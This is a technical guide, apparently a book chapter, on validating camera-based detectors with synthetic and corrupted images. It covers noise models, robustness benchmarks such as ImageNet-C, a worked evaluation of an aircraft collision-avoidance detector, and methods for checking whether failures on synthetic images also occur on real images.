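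Read noise comes from the electronics and doesn't depend on the light. If each photon releases one electron and the read noise is r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio for an average of N photons is N/√(N + r²). With r = 5, the ratio falls from 8.9 to 3.5 when the light drops from 100 photons to 25. To simulate both photon noise and read noise, the software converts each linear value to an expected number of photons, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution, adds Gaussian read noise and converts the result back. A common shortcut is to add equally strong Gaussian noise to every stored value, but then the noise doesn't vary with brightness as it does in a real image.

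In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) provide some evidence that darkening alone is easy to handle for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their strongest darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. They did not test darkening with the matching photon noise, so how much difference the noise makes remains open.

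### Compression

JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their amplitudes:

stored amplitude = q × round(amplitude / q)

If the step q is 4, an amplitude of 9 becomes 8. If q is 20, the amplitude becomes 0 and the pattern disappears. A lower quality setting means larger steps, but different programs convert the same setting into different steps, so testers should record which program they used.

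Testers can also add compression by accident when they save their images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they note that their Gaussian noise images therefore also contain some compression errors. Saving images in a lossless format until step 8 prevents this. A component that receives video also needs tests with a video encoder, whose errors can carry over from one frame to the next.

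### When the original label is still a fair demand

Unlike noise, fog or exposure changes, lens distortion and rotation move the child within the image, so the software has to apply the same change to the masks and boxes. ImageNet-C includes a corruption that stretches small parts of the image. A label such as "frog" for the whole image stays correct after this stretching, but a pixel mask would no longer match the image.

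A correct label can still be an unfair demand if the image no longer contains enough information. A rule of thumb called the Rose criterion gives a rough limit. It requires

contrast × signal-to-noise ratio per pixel × √(number of pixels)

to be at least about 5. At 50 m, the child covers about 120 pixels. If the coat differs from the wall behind it by 10% and the ratio per pixel is 5, the result is 5.5, so the child is just detectable. Fog with 100 m visibility reduces the contrast to 22% of its value and the result to 1.2, even if the total light stays the same. It would be unreasonable to expect any detector to find this child from brightness alone, though colour or movement might help.

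Testers should set two strength limits for each effect before the test. Below the lower limit, the component must give the right answer. Above the upper limit, the image is a negative test case and the component must report that the image is too degraded to process reliably. Between the limits, testers can accept either response. The specification may set these limits directly, for example by requiring the component to work down to a visibility of 150 m.

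### Limits based on human performance

Where the specification doesn't set a limit, people can supply one. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change that doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the component's either. They collected 50 corruptions from a software library and ImageNet-C and kept the 45 that matched a hazard in CV-HAZOP. They then chose eight for their experiment, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and JPEG compression.

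The same setting can affect two images very differently. Brightening a dark photograph helps, for instance, while brightening a bright one hides detail. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible change with

visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how well the altered image preserves the information in the original. They set the value to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

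In an online experiment, about 2,000 people saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each corruption, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse. With frost, accuracy did not drop significantly up to a visual change of 0.84, and people's answers stayed consistent up to 0.91.

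Each corruption has two requirements. For frost, the first applies up to 0.84 and requires the component to be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. The second applies up to 0.91 and requires the component's answers on frosted and original images to match as often as they do for barely altered images. Testers need labels to check the first requirement but not the second.

None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the criterion is very strict. To pass, a network's accuracy loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero. Under Gaussian noise, the widely used network ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61, which gives a sum of 1.45 points. Even a network that lost no accuracy would fail, since its standard deviation would be above zero. Testers who adopt the method should allow a small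 loss, such as two points.

Some failures were much larger. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, one network lost 8 points when the contrast changed. Another ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its answers the same, so checking for unchanged answers, which requires no labels, can reveal problems that measuring accuracy misses.

The limits apply only to the task and the kind of image in the experiment. For frost, the limit for accuracy was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so the pedestrian detector would need its own experiment. Human performance is also only a minimum, because networks can exceed it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed heavily distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best networks matched or outperformed the best participants.

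### Testing without labels

Hu and colleagues' requirement that doesn't use labels is an example of metamorphic testing. Testers change an input in a way that should leave the output the same or alter it predictably, and compare the two outputs. For example, slight noise should leave the pedestrian's box where it was, while mirroring an image 2,000 pixels wide should move a box that spans pixels 1,180 to 1,220 so that it spans 780 to 820. If the box isn't where it should be, testers know that at least one of the two outputs is wrong without having to label the image.

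Metamorphic tests can use large collections of unlabelled video. However, a component can pass them while being consistently wrong. For example, a detector that never finds anyone passes both tests. Generated images already have ground truth, so for them metamorphic tests are mainly useful as an extra check on stability. *TestifAI* also treats corruptions as metamorphic relations, but it counts how many answers remain correct, so it still needs labels.

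Testers can also compare the vectors a network uses to represent an image before and after an edit. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these vectors change under common edits such as JPEG compression. They tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of edit and found the models generally not robust. Their measures also predicted how much accuracy fell in applications that use these vectors.

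### Reporting the results

The most informative result is a curve of performance against strength. Suppose the pedestrian detector must find 90% of children 40 m away:

| Visibility | Children found |
|---|---|
| No fog | 96% |
| 400 m | 95% |
| 200 m | 93% |
| 100 m | 88% |
| 50 m | 41% |

The break point, where the detector drops below the requirement, lies between 200 m and 100 m. Testers can narrow it down with images at 150 m and 120 m. Because the fog strength is in metres, they can compare it directly with the specification, which they couldn't do with a setting such as "fog level 3". In *VisMoDAl* (2025), a model's performance under artificial snow fell markedly at level 4 of 5, but testers can't tell from the level how heavy the snow was.

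An accuracy curve can hide changes in individual images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts each pair of clean and altered images into five groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, and two different wrong answers. If fog causes 10 new errors in 100 images and corrects 8 old ones, accuracy falls by only two points although 18 answers have changed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' probabilities less reliable. Testers should therefore keep the result for every image.

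These records also help testers decide which images to try under real conditions. Wei and colleagues ranked images by how badly 44 classifiers performed on corrupted versions of them, then compared the ranking with failures on photographs of the images taken from a screen or a print. With mild changes in the camera and lighting, the worst-ranked 20% of images accounted for 67% of the failures from the screen and 45% of those from prints. When the images were ranked by confidence on the clean versions instead, the worst-ranked 20% accounted for 58% and 36%.

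Effects also occur together. If a detector is right on 90% of blurred images and 80% of dark ones, and the effects are independent, it should be right on 72% of images with both. A lower measured figure means the combination is especially harmful. *TestifAI* uses the results for one or two effects to predict those for three or four. In its five benchmarks, the error of the overall estimate was below 7%, and the network processed 60–80% fewer inputs. Such estimates are useful for planning, but testers should still run any combination that matters for safety.

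To compare many models, researchers often reduce the curves to a single number, the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, they add up the error rates at all five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mCE is the average over all corruptions, and lower is better. It doesn't show the corruption strength at which a model starts to fail. A model with an error rate of 26% at every strength gets the same score as one with 10% at the first four strengths and 90% at the last.

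### ImageNet-C and its successors

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the mCE with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, better than AlexNet's 100%, but it was also more accurate on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative mCE, which measures only how far the error rate rises above its value on clean images. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

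Recent models do much better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better, for an image model trained without labels. In the same comparison, its predecessor DINOv2 scores 24.1, while PEcore and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images with text, score 22.7 and 30.0. Scores from different papers are harder to compare because, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes, researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. That paper reports a plain average error alongside the mCE.

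Low error scores may also reflect familiarity with the distortions. ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on effects missing from their training images, but Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training. Their own benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models, whose results levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. Among nine models trained on LAION images, accuracy on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27%, compared with about 10% on other common benchmarks of this kind.

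LAION-C is better suited to studying how well models handle unfamiliar distortions than to validating a pedestrian detector, since cameras don't produce distortions like its mosaics. If a detector's specified domain includes fog, it has to work in fog, even if fog is familiar from training.

*VLM-RobustBench* is closer to practical use. It tests vision-language models with 42 corruptions at three strengths and seven simple changes, such as turning the image upside down, for 133 settings in total. Saxena and colleagues used their own error measure, so the results aren't comparable with the mCE. Nine recent models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families answered 85–91% of the questions in the MMBench set correctly when the images were clean. Depending on the model, 64–91% of the mild corruptions lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the worst setting lowered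 it by 26–34 points.

The largest losses came from resampling and warping the image, not from noise or strong compression. Many systems resize images before the network receives them, so the test should include the component's own resizing. The researchers also asked the questions without images to see how much the models could answer from the text alone. One Qwen3-VL model scored 90% with clean images and 42% without images. Its worst loss was 30 points, nearly two-thirds of the 48 points it gained from seeing the images.

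### Generic libraries and sensor models

General image libraries such as imgaug and Albumentations offer dozens of corruptions that can be applied to any image. They are useful for quickly checking whether a component is more sensitive to blur or to noise. But most of their settings have no physical unit, so it's hard to link a result to a particular camera.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) lets testers change properties of the sensor, such as focal length, aperture, pixel size and quantum efficiency, the share of photons that the sensor converts into electrons. An engineer can use it to check whether a cheaper lens with a smaller aperture would still be good enough. NRTK uses pyBSM, an open-source model of how light travels to a sensor and becomes an image. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* groups the effects into those that occur before, in and after the sensor.

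Realistic settings don't guarantee realistic images. The toolkit's documentation describes its results as signs of possible sensitivity, not proof that a component will fail in operation, and recommends collecting real data for the effects that cause large losses. Applying a simulated sensor to a photograph adds blur and noise to those already introduced by the camera. Testers can avoid this by starting with a clean render, provided they first switch off the renderer's own blur and tone curve.

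For the pedestrian detector, testers could screen many effects with a generic library, then simulate the harmful ones using measurements from the real camera. They can measure the camera's read noise from pictures taken with the lens cap on, and its photon noise from repeated pictures of an evenly lit grey card. If simulated images of the card don't have the same noise at the same brightness, the simulation settings need correcting before the test begins.

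## Running and scoring the test: an aircraft detector worked through

The 2016 study of the aircraft detector describes one test from the first questions to a comparison with real footage. The prototype that Murschitz and colleagues tested has to find gliders, ultralights and other aircraft that don't transmit their position and so can't be detected by existing collision-avoidance systems. It keeps a model of the background and treats any region that differs from it as a flying object. A filter discards very small regions as noise. In a finished system, further software would track the detected objects from frame to frame and steer the aircraft away from them, but the team tested only the detector because scoring a tracker is more complicated.

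### Questions, domain and scenarios

The testers and developers had three main questions:

- How do different backgrounds affect the number of false alarms?
- How does the type of flying object affect the number of missed detections?
- How do detections depend on an approaching aircraft's path and distance?

They generated a separate set of images for each question, all from one domain model. Besides the limits on altitude, speed and weather, the model specifies what a scene can contain:

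| Part of the scene | Options |
|---|---|
| Flying objects (none to three) | Airbus A340-600, Robin DR400 light aircraft, ASW 20 glider, EC135 helicopter, hot-air balloon, flock of geese |
| Sky | Single colour, colour gradient, empty sky, three skies with clouds |
| Ground | City, village, countryside |

Each type of object has its own speed range and rules of motion. Planes, for instance, can't fly backwards. The six scenarios are:

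| Scenario | Situation |
|---|---|
| Head-on | The other aircraft approaches on a collision course from ahead |
| Converging | The two flight paths cross |
| Overtaking | The other aircraft comes from behind and passes |
| Following | The camera aircraft flies behind the other one |
| Parallel | The two flight paths are parallel |
| Null | No flying object is visible |

If a type can occur more than once, there are 84 ways to choose up to three objects from six types. The published tests use only the seven with no object or a single object. They provide no evidence of how the detector performs with two aircraft at once, although the domain includes that case.

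### Matching regions to aircraft

To score a frame, the software first has to decide which marked region belongs to which object. The rule comes from Özdemir, Aksoy and colleagues, who developed it in *Performance Measures for Object Detection Evaluation* to score programs that find buildings in satellite images. It chooses the matches that maximise

total overlap = sum of the shared pixels of all matched pairs

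A matched pair must share at least one pixel. An object can match several regions, and a region can match several objects, but a pair isn't allowed if its object and its region both have other matches.

Suppose a frame shows an Airbus and a glider close together, and the detector marks three regions. The table gives how many pixels each region shares with each aircraft.

| | Airbus | Glider |
|---|---|---|
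| Region 1 | 300 | 0 |
| Region 2 | 150 | 40 |
| Region 3 | 0 | 0 |

Matching regions 1 and 2 to the Airbus gives a total of 450 pixels. Matching region 1 to the Airbus and region 2 to the glider gives only 340. Counting all three overlaps would give 490, but the rule forbids this because the Airbus would have two regions while region 2 also had two aircraft. The best permitted total is therefore 450. The glider counts as a missed detection even though region 2 overlaps it, and region 3 is a false alarm.

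Özdemir and colleagues also calculate

precision = (regions − false alarms) / regions

recall = (objects − missed detections) / objects

which here gives a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1/2.

The original method also records when a detector splits one object into several regions or merges several objects into one, but Murschitz and colleagues count only missed detections and false alarms as errors. Ignoring splits makes sense, since two regions on one Airbus still produce a warning in the right direction. Ignoring merges is riskier, because the avoidance software might steer away from one aircraft and towards the other. The adapted rule considers a region's position and size but not its shape. Murschitz and colleagues don't give the tolerances.

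The choice of matching rule can change the result considerably. Özdemir and colleagues applied three rules to the same artificial image with the same detector output:

| Matching rule | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At most one region per object | 3 | 4 |
| Overlap of at least 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Largest total overlap | 1 | 3 |

The rule with the largest total overlap is the most lenient of the three here, partly because a single shared pixel can be enough for a match.

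### From frames to warnings

AIT reports the share of frames with at least one false alarm or missed detection. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a detector, but a pilot needs a warning in time, and the same share of missed frames can have very different consequences. For example, the system in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reports an aircraft only after finding one in nearly the same place in a set number of successive frames.

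Suppose that number is three, and an aircraft is visible for 30 frames. One detector misses every third frame and another misses the first ten. Both find the aircraft in 20 frames, so they get the same score. But the first never finds it in three frames in a row, so it never gives a warning, while the second gives one at frame 13.

A better measure for the complete system would be the distance at which the first warning appears. ASSURE's *A18 Final Report* (2021), from a US research programme on drones, supports this, finding that range and field of view had the greatest effect of the detection system's characteristics on whether aircraft kept a safe distance from each other.

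### Frames and objects left out

In a preliminary experiment, false alarms dropped significantly after the first four frames of each sequence, so the team excluded the start of every sequence from the scores. Five frames of start-up errors would affect an eighth of the result in a 40-frame sequence, but on a real flight they would last only half a second at ten frames per second. A restart in mid-flight would cause the same errors at a worse moment, so the start-up phase is worth testing separately.

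The exact cut-off is unclear because Murschitz and colleagues require a frame number of at least five in one sentence and larger than five in another. The difference of one frame per sequence hardly affects the percentages but would prevent others from reproducing them exactly.

In the test of object types, the team also excluded frames in which the object covered fewer than 225 pixels, the area of a 15 by 15 square, or 0.062% of the 752 by 480 image. They needed this limit because the objects fly into and out of the picture, and it would be unfair to demand a detection when only a wingtip is visible.

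However, the limit also removes small, distant aircraft that are entirely inside the picture. The area of an object in the image is

area in pixels = (focal length / distance)² × visible area in square metres

Murschitz and colleagues do not state the focal length. If it is 800 pixels, which gives a field of view of about 50 degrees, a glider with a frontal area of 2 m² would reach the 225-pixel limit at a distance of 75 m. At a closing speed of 70 m/s, this is about one second before the collision. An Airbus with a frontal area of 100 m² would reach the limit at 533 m.

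If these assumptions are roughly right, the results for head-on gliders describe only the last second, when a warning comes too late. Testers could keep the small objects and report results separately for each size range, excluding only objects cut off by the edge of the picture.

### False alarms over the city

The background test used the null scenario, so any region the detector marked was a false alarm. The team combined the six skies with the three grounds and flew the virtual camera along five paths for each of the 18 combinations. At 40 frames per path, this produced 3,600 frames, or six minutes of video at ten frames per second. Removing the start-up frames left about 3,150.

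The detector coped with most backgrounds, but the city caused far more false alarms than the others. Murschitz and colleagues considered two explanations. The detector's background model might be sensitive to fine detail and abrupt changes, which would be a real weakness, or the rendered city might be unrealistically sharp. They argued that in real images, limited depth of field blurs the ground and particles in the air make its colours paler.

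They rendered the images again with simulated haze and got fewer false alarms. They then used haze in the remaining tests. This raises the question of how much adjustment is acceptable, since enough haze would hide any city.

Both explanations could be true, since haze removes fine detail and would also help a detector that is too sensitive to it. On a very clear day, the first set of images may be closer to what the camera records. With a visibility of 10 km, the ground 2 km away keeps 55% of its contrast, but with a visibility of 50 km it keeps 89%. Murschitz and colleagues do not report the strength of their haze, so one can't tell which kind of day they simulated.

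The point about depth of field is less convincing. A camera that looks for distant aircraft should be focused far away. With a 3 mm aperture and a focal length of 800 pixels, a lens focused at infinity blurs the ground 500 m away by less than a hundredth of a pixel.

Most of the remaining false alarms were on the sharp edges of mountains. Murschitz and colleagues call this a positive side effect, because a pilot should avoid mountains too. But if the detector is supposed to warn about mountains, the requirements should include them and the ground truth should mark them as obstacles. A missed mountain would then count as an error, which it doesn't in this test.

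The background test is smaller than its frame count suggests. The 200 frames for each combination come from only five paths, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the detector gave a false alarm in every frame of one path and in none of the other four, the result would be 20%. *Aerial Collision Avoidance*, AIT's project page on the same detector, describes a different run with 32 sequences of 20 frames per combination. The first four frames of each sequence didn't count, which left 512. In that run, one bad sequence would raise the result by only about three percentage points. For the same rendering time, many short sequences are usually more informative than a few long ones.

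### Which objects the detector missed

In the second test, each sequence contained one flying object, whose speed, start position and end position varied. Some combinations of object and scenario were impossible. Only the Airbus could overtake the camera aircraft, because no other object was faster than it.

The detector missed slow objects more often than fast ones and had trouble with the balloon, the slowest object. It also had trouble with the glider, whose wings are thin, and never detected the geese. It did much better in the converging scenario than in the others. Parallel flight, which the team had expected to be difficult, was only slightly harder than the rest, and the difference was not significant.

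The effect of speed is hard to separate from that of shape, because the six objects differ in both. The balloon and the geese are all slow, but the balloon is huge and the geese are tiny. A cleaner test would change only the speed of one model, such as the helicopter. This is easy with generated images and would show whether slowness alone causes missed detections.

The advantage of the converging scenario may also have more than one cause. Murschitz and colleagues note that it has the fewest restrictions and produced the most frames. The larger number of frames makes its result more reliable than those of scenarios where few frames passed the filter, but it doesn't make an aircraft easier to find. The scenario may contain more flights that are close to the camera or seen from the side. Comparing only frames in which the aircraft has the same size and speed in the image would show whether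 the scenario itself makes a difference.

### Straight towards the camera

The third test covered head-on flights, which the team considered the most critical. In each sequence, an Airbus flew towards the camera at constant speed. The team used low-discrepancy sampling to spread the starting points evenly. According to the project page, there were about a hundred sequences, differing only in starting position. The team plotted each starting point as an arrow, coloured by the share of frames in which the detector missed the Airbus.

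The detector missed the Airbus more often when it started farther away. It also seemed to detect the aircraft later when it approached from straight ahead than from the side. According to the project page, more tests would probably be needed to confirm this.

Murschitz and colleagues attribute this result to the noise filter, which removes small and thin structures. This is possible, since an Airbus seen from the front is a fairly small fuselage with thin wings. Another possible explanation is the geometry of a collision. When two aircraft on a collision course keep a constant speed and direction, each sees the other at a constant angle, so the other aircraft grows in the image but doesn't move across it.

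For a focal length of 800 pixels, compare an aircraft on a collision course with one that will pass 50 m to the right:

| Distance ahead | Collision course: offset | Position in image | Passing aircraft: offset | Position in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 50 m | 80 pixels | 50 m | 80 pixels |
| 400 m | 40 m | 80 pixels | 50 m | 100 pixels |

The passing aircraft moves 20 pixels to the side, while the other stays in place. A detector that looks for changes against a background can easily absorb a stationary aircraft into it. This could also explain why the detector misses slow objects. If the Airbus always flew in the same direction in the test, the sequences that started to the side were passing flights, which would fit this explanation.

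The detector can now also be tested on real footage of aircraft that appear to be on a collision course. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) contains 55,521 images in 15 sequences of a plane approaching a stationary camera on the ground. It mentions stationary aircraft as a problem for methods that compare successive frames. For *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection*, two planes flew one behind the other, about 150 m apart in altitude, so that the leading plane hardly moved against the background. Both set-ups recreate the appearance of a collision course without the danger.

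Rendering could still help separate the two explanations. Testers could repeat the head-on flights with the noise filter switched off, then render an Airbus of the same size that drifts sideways across the image. If switching off the filter makes little difference but the drift makes the Airbus much easier to find, the lack of movement is the more likely cause.

### Checking the nine observations

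Murschitz and colleagues drew nine observations from the tests, then checked them by looking for similar situations in footage from a real aircraft and by asking whether the detector's algorithm would explain the behaviour.

| | Observation | Check | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector copes with most backgrounds | Clouds in real footage caused no significant problems | Real footage, but only for skies |
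| 2 | Cities cause most false alarms | Houses in low-level footage also caused false alarms | Similar real footage |
| 3 | Haze reduces false alarms | A physical argument | No independent check |
| 4 | Other false alarms are on mountain edges | No footage of mountains, so the team used the houses again | Analogy |
| 5 | The detector misses slow objects more often | It also missed a hovering drone in real footage | Similar real footage |
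| 6 | It misses thin or disconnected objects | The noise filter removes small regions | Good explanation |
| 7 | The balloon confuses it | It treats anything that fills most of the image as background | Good explanation at close range |
| 8 | It does best in the converging scenario | None | Unconfirmed |
| 9 | It misses aircraft coming straight at it more often | The noise filter again | Possible explanation |

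Murschitz and colleagues conclude that they verified eight of the nine observations, all except the converging scenario. That count is generous, because real footage supports only three (the skies, the buildings and the slow objects). The way the algorithm works explains two more (the thin objects and, in part, the balloon). The other four remain open, although some may well be true.

An explanation based on how the algorithm works can be strong evidence that a failure will also occur in real images. If the filter deletes every region below a certain size, it will delete a small goose in a photograph as well as in a rendered image. The team recommended a camera with higher resolution, which would give each goose more pixels. The explanation for the balloon applies only at close range, because with a focal length of 800 pixels, a balloon 20 m across fills half the image only when it is within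 about 33 m. If the detector also missed the balloon at greater distances, there must be another cause, such as the balloon's low speed.

Comparing real flights over the same city on clear and hazy days could show whether real haze also reduces false alarms. Without that comparison, the test shows only that simulated haze reduces false alarms over rendered cities.

The most impressive check involved a hovering drone. The synthetic test had shown that slow objects were a problem, so the team searched their recordings for one. In a couple of gigabytes of video, they found a segment of a few hundred frames that nobody had labelled, because nobody had considered it critical before. Guiding such searches is a good reason to run a synthetic test, even if one doesn't fully trust its percentages. But a single clip can't establish how often the detector misses slow objects, because that also requires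 counting the ones it detects.

Murschitz and colleagues searched for real examples of failures they already knew from the synthetic test, so the check couldn't reveal failures that the test had missed. They acknowledge that they don't know how many failures it missed.

AIT and the manufacturer Diamond Aircraft also demonstrated a camera-based collision-avoidance system on a twin-engined DA42. Diamond Aircraft's *Made in Austria* describes a system that combines ordinary and thermal cameras. The document doesn't give detection rates or state whether the system developed from the tested prototype, so we can't use the flights to resolve the open observations.

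### A part in free fall

The detector's errors are easy to count, but some components return a shape, and testers then need to measure its distance from the true shape. One example is an early version of Zero Gravity 3D (ZG3D), a Spanish inspection system that AIT tested in the EMC2 project. It photographs a falling part from many sides and reconstructs the part's shape. According to AIT's project page *Multi-View Object Reconstruction*, the team rendered images of six types of object for ZG3D, including a screw and an angle bracket. The 3D models behind the images were the ground truth, and the results cover ten orientations of each object.

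The score was the Hausdorff distance. For every point on the original surface, the software measures the distance to the nearest point on the reconstruction, and it keeps the largest of these distances. It then does the same from the reconstruction to the original. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results.

Distances must be measured in both directions between the original and the reconstruction. Suppose a part has a pin 5 mm long and 1 mm thick, and the reconstruction leaves it out. No point on the reconstruction is more than 0.5 mm from the original, but the tip of the real pin is 5 mm from the reconstruction, so the Hausdorff distance is 5 mm. If the rest of the part has a surface of 2,000 mm² and is perfectly reconstructed, the mean distance from the original to the reconstruction is only about 0.02 mm, so a test based on the mean could easily miss the error.

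AIT's poster *VITRO* reports that complex shapes caused trouble but reflections and materials didn't, which is plausible given how ZG3D works. *A System for In-Line 3D Inspection without Hidden Surfaces* (Perez-Cortes, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version with 16 cameras. It extracts the part's silhouette from each image, then starts with a solid block and carves away everything that falls outside at least one silhouette. A change in surface colour doesn't matter as long as the silhouette stays the same. But no silhouette can show the inside of a dent, so the reconstruction fills the dent in.

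The developers are more cautious about materials than AIT is. They warn that very shiny or dark surfaces could make it harder to separate the object from the background, which could affect camera calibration. AIT's result applies only to the materials and lighting in its rendered scenes.

Perez-Cortes and colleagues also ran their own test with rendered images, using 900 orientations of each object. A spring had the largest errors in surface area and volume, because the carving left material inside its coils. But the cube and the cylinder had larger errors in maximum distance, which the developers attribute to the flat sides of these shapes. The hardest shape therefore depends on the measure, so testers should choose a measure that reflects the defects they need to find.

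### What the test report should record

ASSURE drew up a plan for its flight tests that covered the locations, dates, systems, objectives, data collection, metrics and even the structure of the test reports. A test with generated images has no location or weather to write down, but it has settings that affect the result just as much. For the aircraft detector, another engineer would need to know:

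- **Component:** the version of the detector and its settings, including the size limit of the noise filter.
- **Scenes:** the domain model, the parameter values of every test case and the version of the renderer. Murschitz and colleagues left out the formal domain model for lack of space.
- **Camera and effects:** the focal length, the exposure and the strength of the haze.
- **Scoring:** the matching rule with its tolerances for position and size.
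- **Exclusions:** how many frames each rule removed, and how the detector did on them. The aircraft study gives only the number that remained for each combination of object and scenario.
- **Sample size:** the number of independent sequences as well as the number of frames.
- **Requirement:** the result that the component had to achieve, fixed before the test. The aircraft study has no pass mark, which is fine for finding faults in a prototype but leaves nothing to judge a finished product by.
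- **Checks on real images:** what footage the team searched and what they failed to find. Murschitz and colleagues openly report several unsuccessful searches, but for legal reasons they could print only a similar picture in place of the real frame with the houses.

Archiving the detector's output for every frame, including the excluded ones, also helps. Another engineer could then check whether the conclusions hold under a stricter matching rule or a different size limit, without access to the detector.

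## Checking that failures on synthetic images occur on real ones

If the pedestrian detector misses a child in a rendered image, the developers need to know whether it would also miss a real child in the same situation before they change the detector. In the aircraft study, the team tried to check this by searching recorded flights for similar moments. A more systematic method is to make synthetic copies of real scenes and compare the detector's results on each copy and its original. But testers first have to decide in what respect a copy should match the original.

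### Four kinds of fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four kinds of fidelity. All four start from a scene description, such as "a child 10 m ahead, a parked car on the right, rain", and from the set of all real images that would fit it. A synthetic image is faithful if at least one of these real images satisfies

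difference(synthetic image, real image) ≤ tolerance

The four kinds differ in what the testers compare:

| Kind of fidelity | What the testers compare |
|---|---|
| Input value | The pixels |
| Latent feature | The numbers that the network computes in chosen inner layers |
| Output value | The objects, boxes or other results that the component returns |
| Safety-aware | Only the results that matter for safety, which must be the same |

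Input value fidelity is the only kind of fidelity that doesn't depend on the component under test. Latent feature fidelity suggests that the network processes the real and synthetic images similarly, but its outputs can still differ because later layers can amplify a small difference.

Cheng and colleagues explain safety-aware fidelity using an emergency braking system with one car close ahead of it and another far away. If the detector misses both cars in the real image but only the far one in the synthetic image, the synthetic image isn't faithful, because it doesn't reproduce the dangerous error of missing the close car. If the detector finds both cars in one image and misses only the far one in the other, the difference doesn't affect safety. A synthetic image on which the detector fails can also be faithful, if the detector makes the same dangerous mistake on the real one.

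These definitions are lenient because a single matching real image is enough. If the detector misses the child in one of a thousand real photographs that fit the description, a synthetic image in which it misses the child counts as faithful, although the failure is rare. Testers usually have only a few real images for each description, which makes the check stricter. The closest of those few can't be closer than the closest of all possible images, so the measured difference may be too large but not too small.

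### What similar pixels guarantee

Many developers aim for images that look real. A short lemma by Cheng and colleagues specifies when this is enough. Suppose the component is locally robust around a synthetic image, meaning that there is a radius r for which

if difference(synthetic image, any other image) < r, then difference(their outputs) < ε

If a real image of the scene lies within this radius, the component's outputs on the real and synthetic images differ by less than ε, because the real image is one of the "other images" in the condition.

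For example, suppose the detector's confidence that it sees the child changes by less than 0.05 as long as no pixel changes by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. A copy that is accurate to within 2 at every pixel will then give a confidence within 0.05 of the photograph's. But that accuracy is very hard to achieve. In the earlier overexposure example, the shaded coat had a value of 122 and the wall behind it 153. If the renderer draws the edge of the coat one pixel too far to the left, the pixels there are off by 31, and the guarantee no longer applies even though nobody looking at the image would notice the error.

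A photorealistic copy of a photograph can mislead a test, because the detector may miss a child in the copy that it would find in the photograph, or find one that it would miss there. Cheng and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people can't see but that alter a network's answer.

Under the lemma, a crude image can still give the right result. For example, the aircraft detector's noise filter deletes a small goose no matter how badly its feathers are drawn. Testers can't tell from an image's appearance whether a failure is real, so they have to run the component on both the synthetic and real versions.

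### Comparing matched pairs

To make a matched pair, testers photograph a real scene and record the camera's position and lens, the time of day and where the objects are. They build the same scene from these measurements and render it with the same camera settings. To check that the objects are in the right place, they lay the mask computed for the rendered image over the photograph. They then run the component on both images and score the results by the same rules.

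As an invented example, take 100 pairs, each with one child whom the detector has to find:

| | Missed in the photograph | Found in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the synthetic image | 12 | 18 |
| Found in the synthetic image | 3 | 67 |

The detector fails on 30 synthetic images, and for 12 of them (40%) it also fails on the corresponding photograph. Those 12 are 80% of the 15 photographs on which it fails.

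Developers need both percentages. If few synthetic failures also occur on real images, developers waste time on problems that don't exist outside the renderer. If the test finds few of the real failures, a component may do well on synthetic images and still have a dangerous weakness. Both percentages are uncertain because there are so few failures. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 25–58% for the share of synthetic failures that are real and 55–93% for the share of real failures found.

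The overall agreement is less useful. The detector gets the same result on both images in 79 of the 100 pairs. But if the synthetic images were so easy that the detector never failed on them, the agreement would rise to 85% even though the test would be useless. Comparing failure rates can also mislead, because the detector could miss 15 children in the photographs and 15 different children in the synthetic images.

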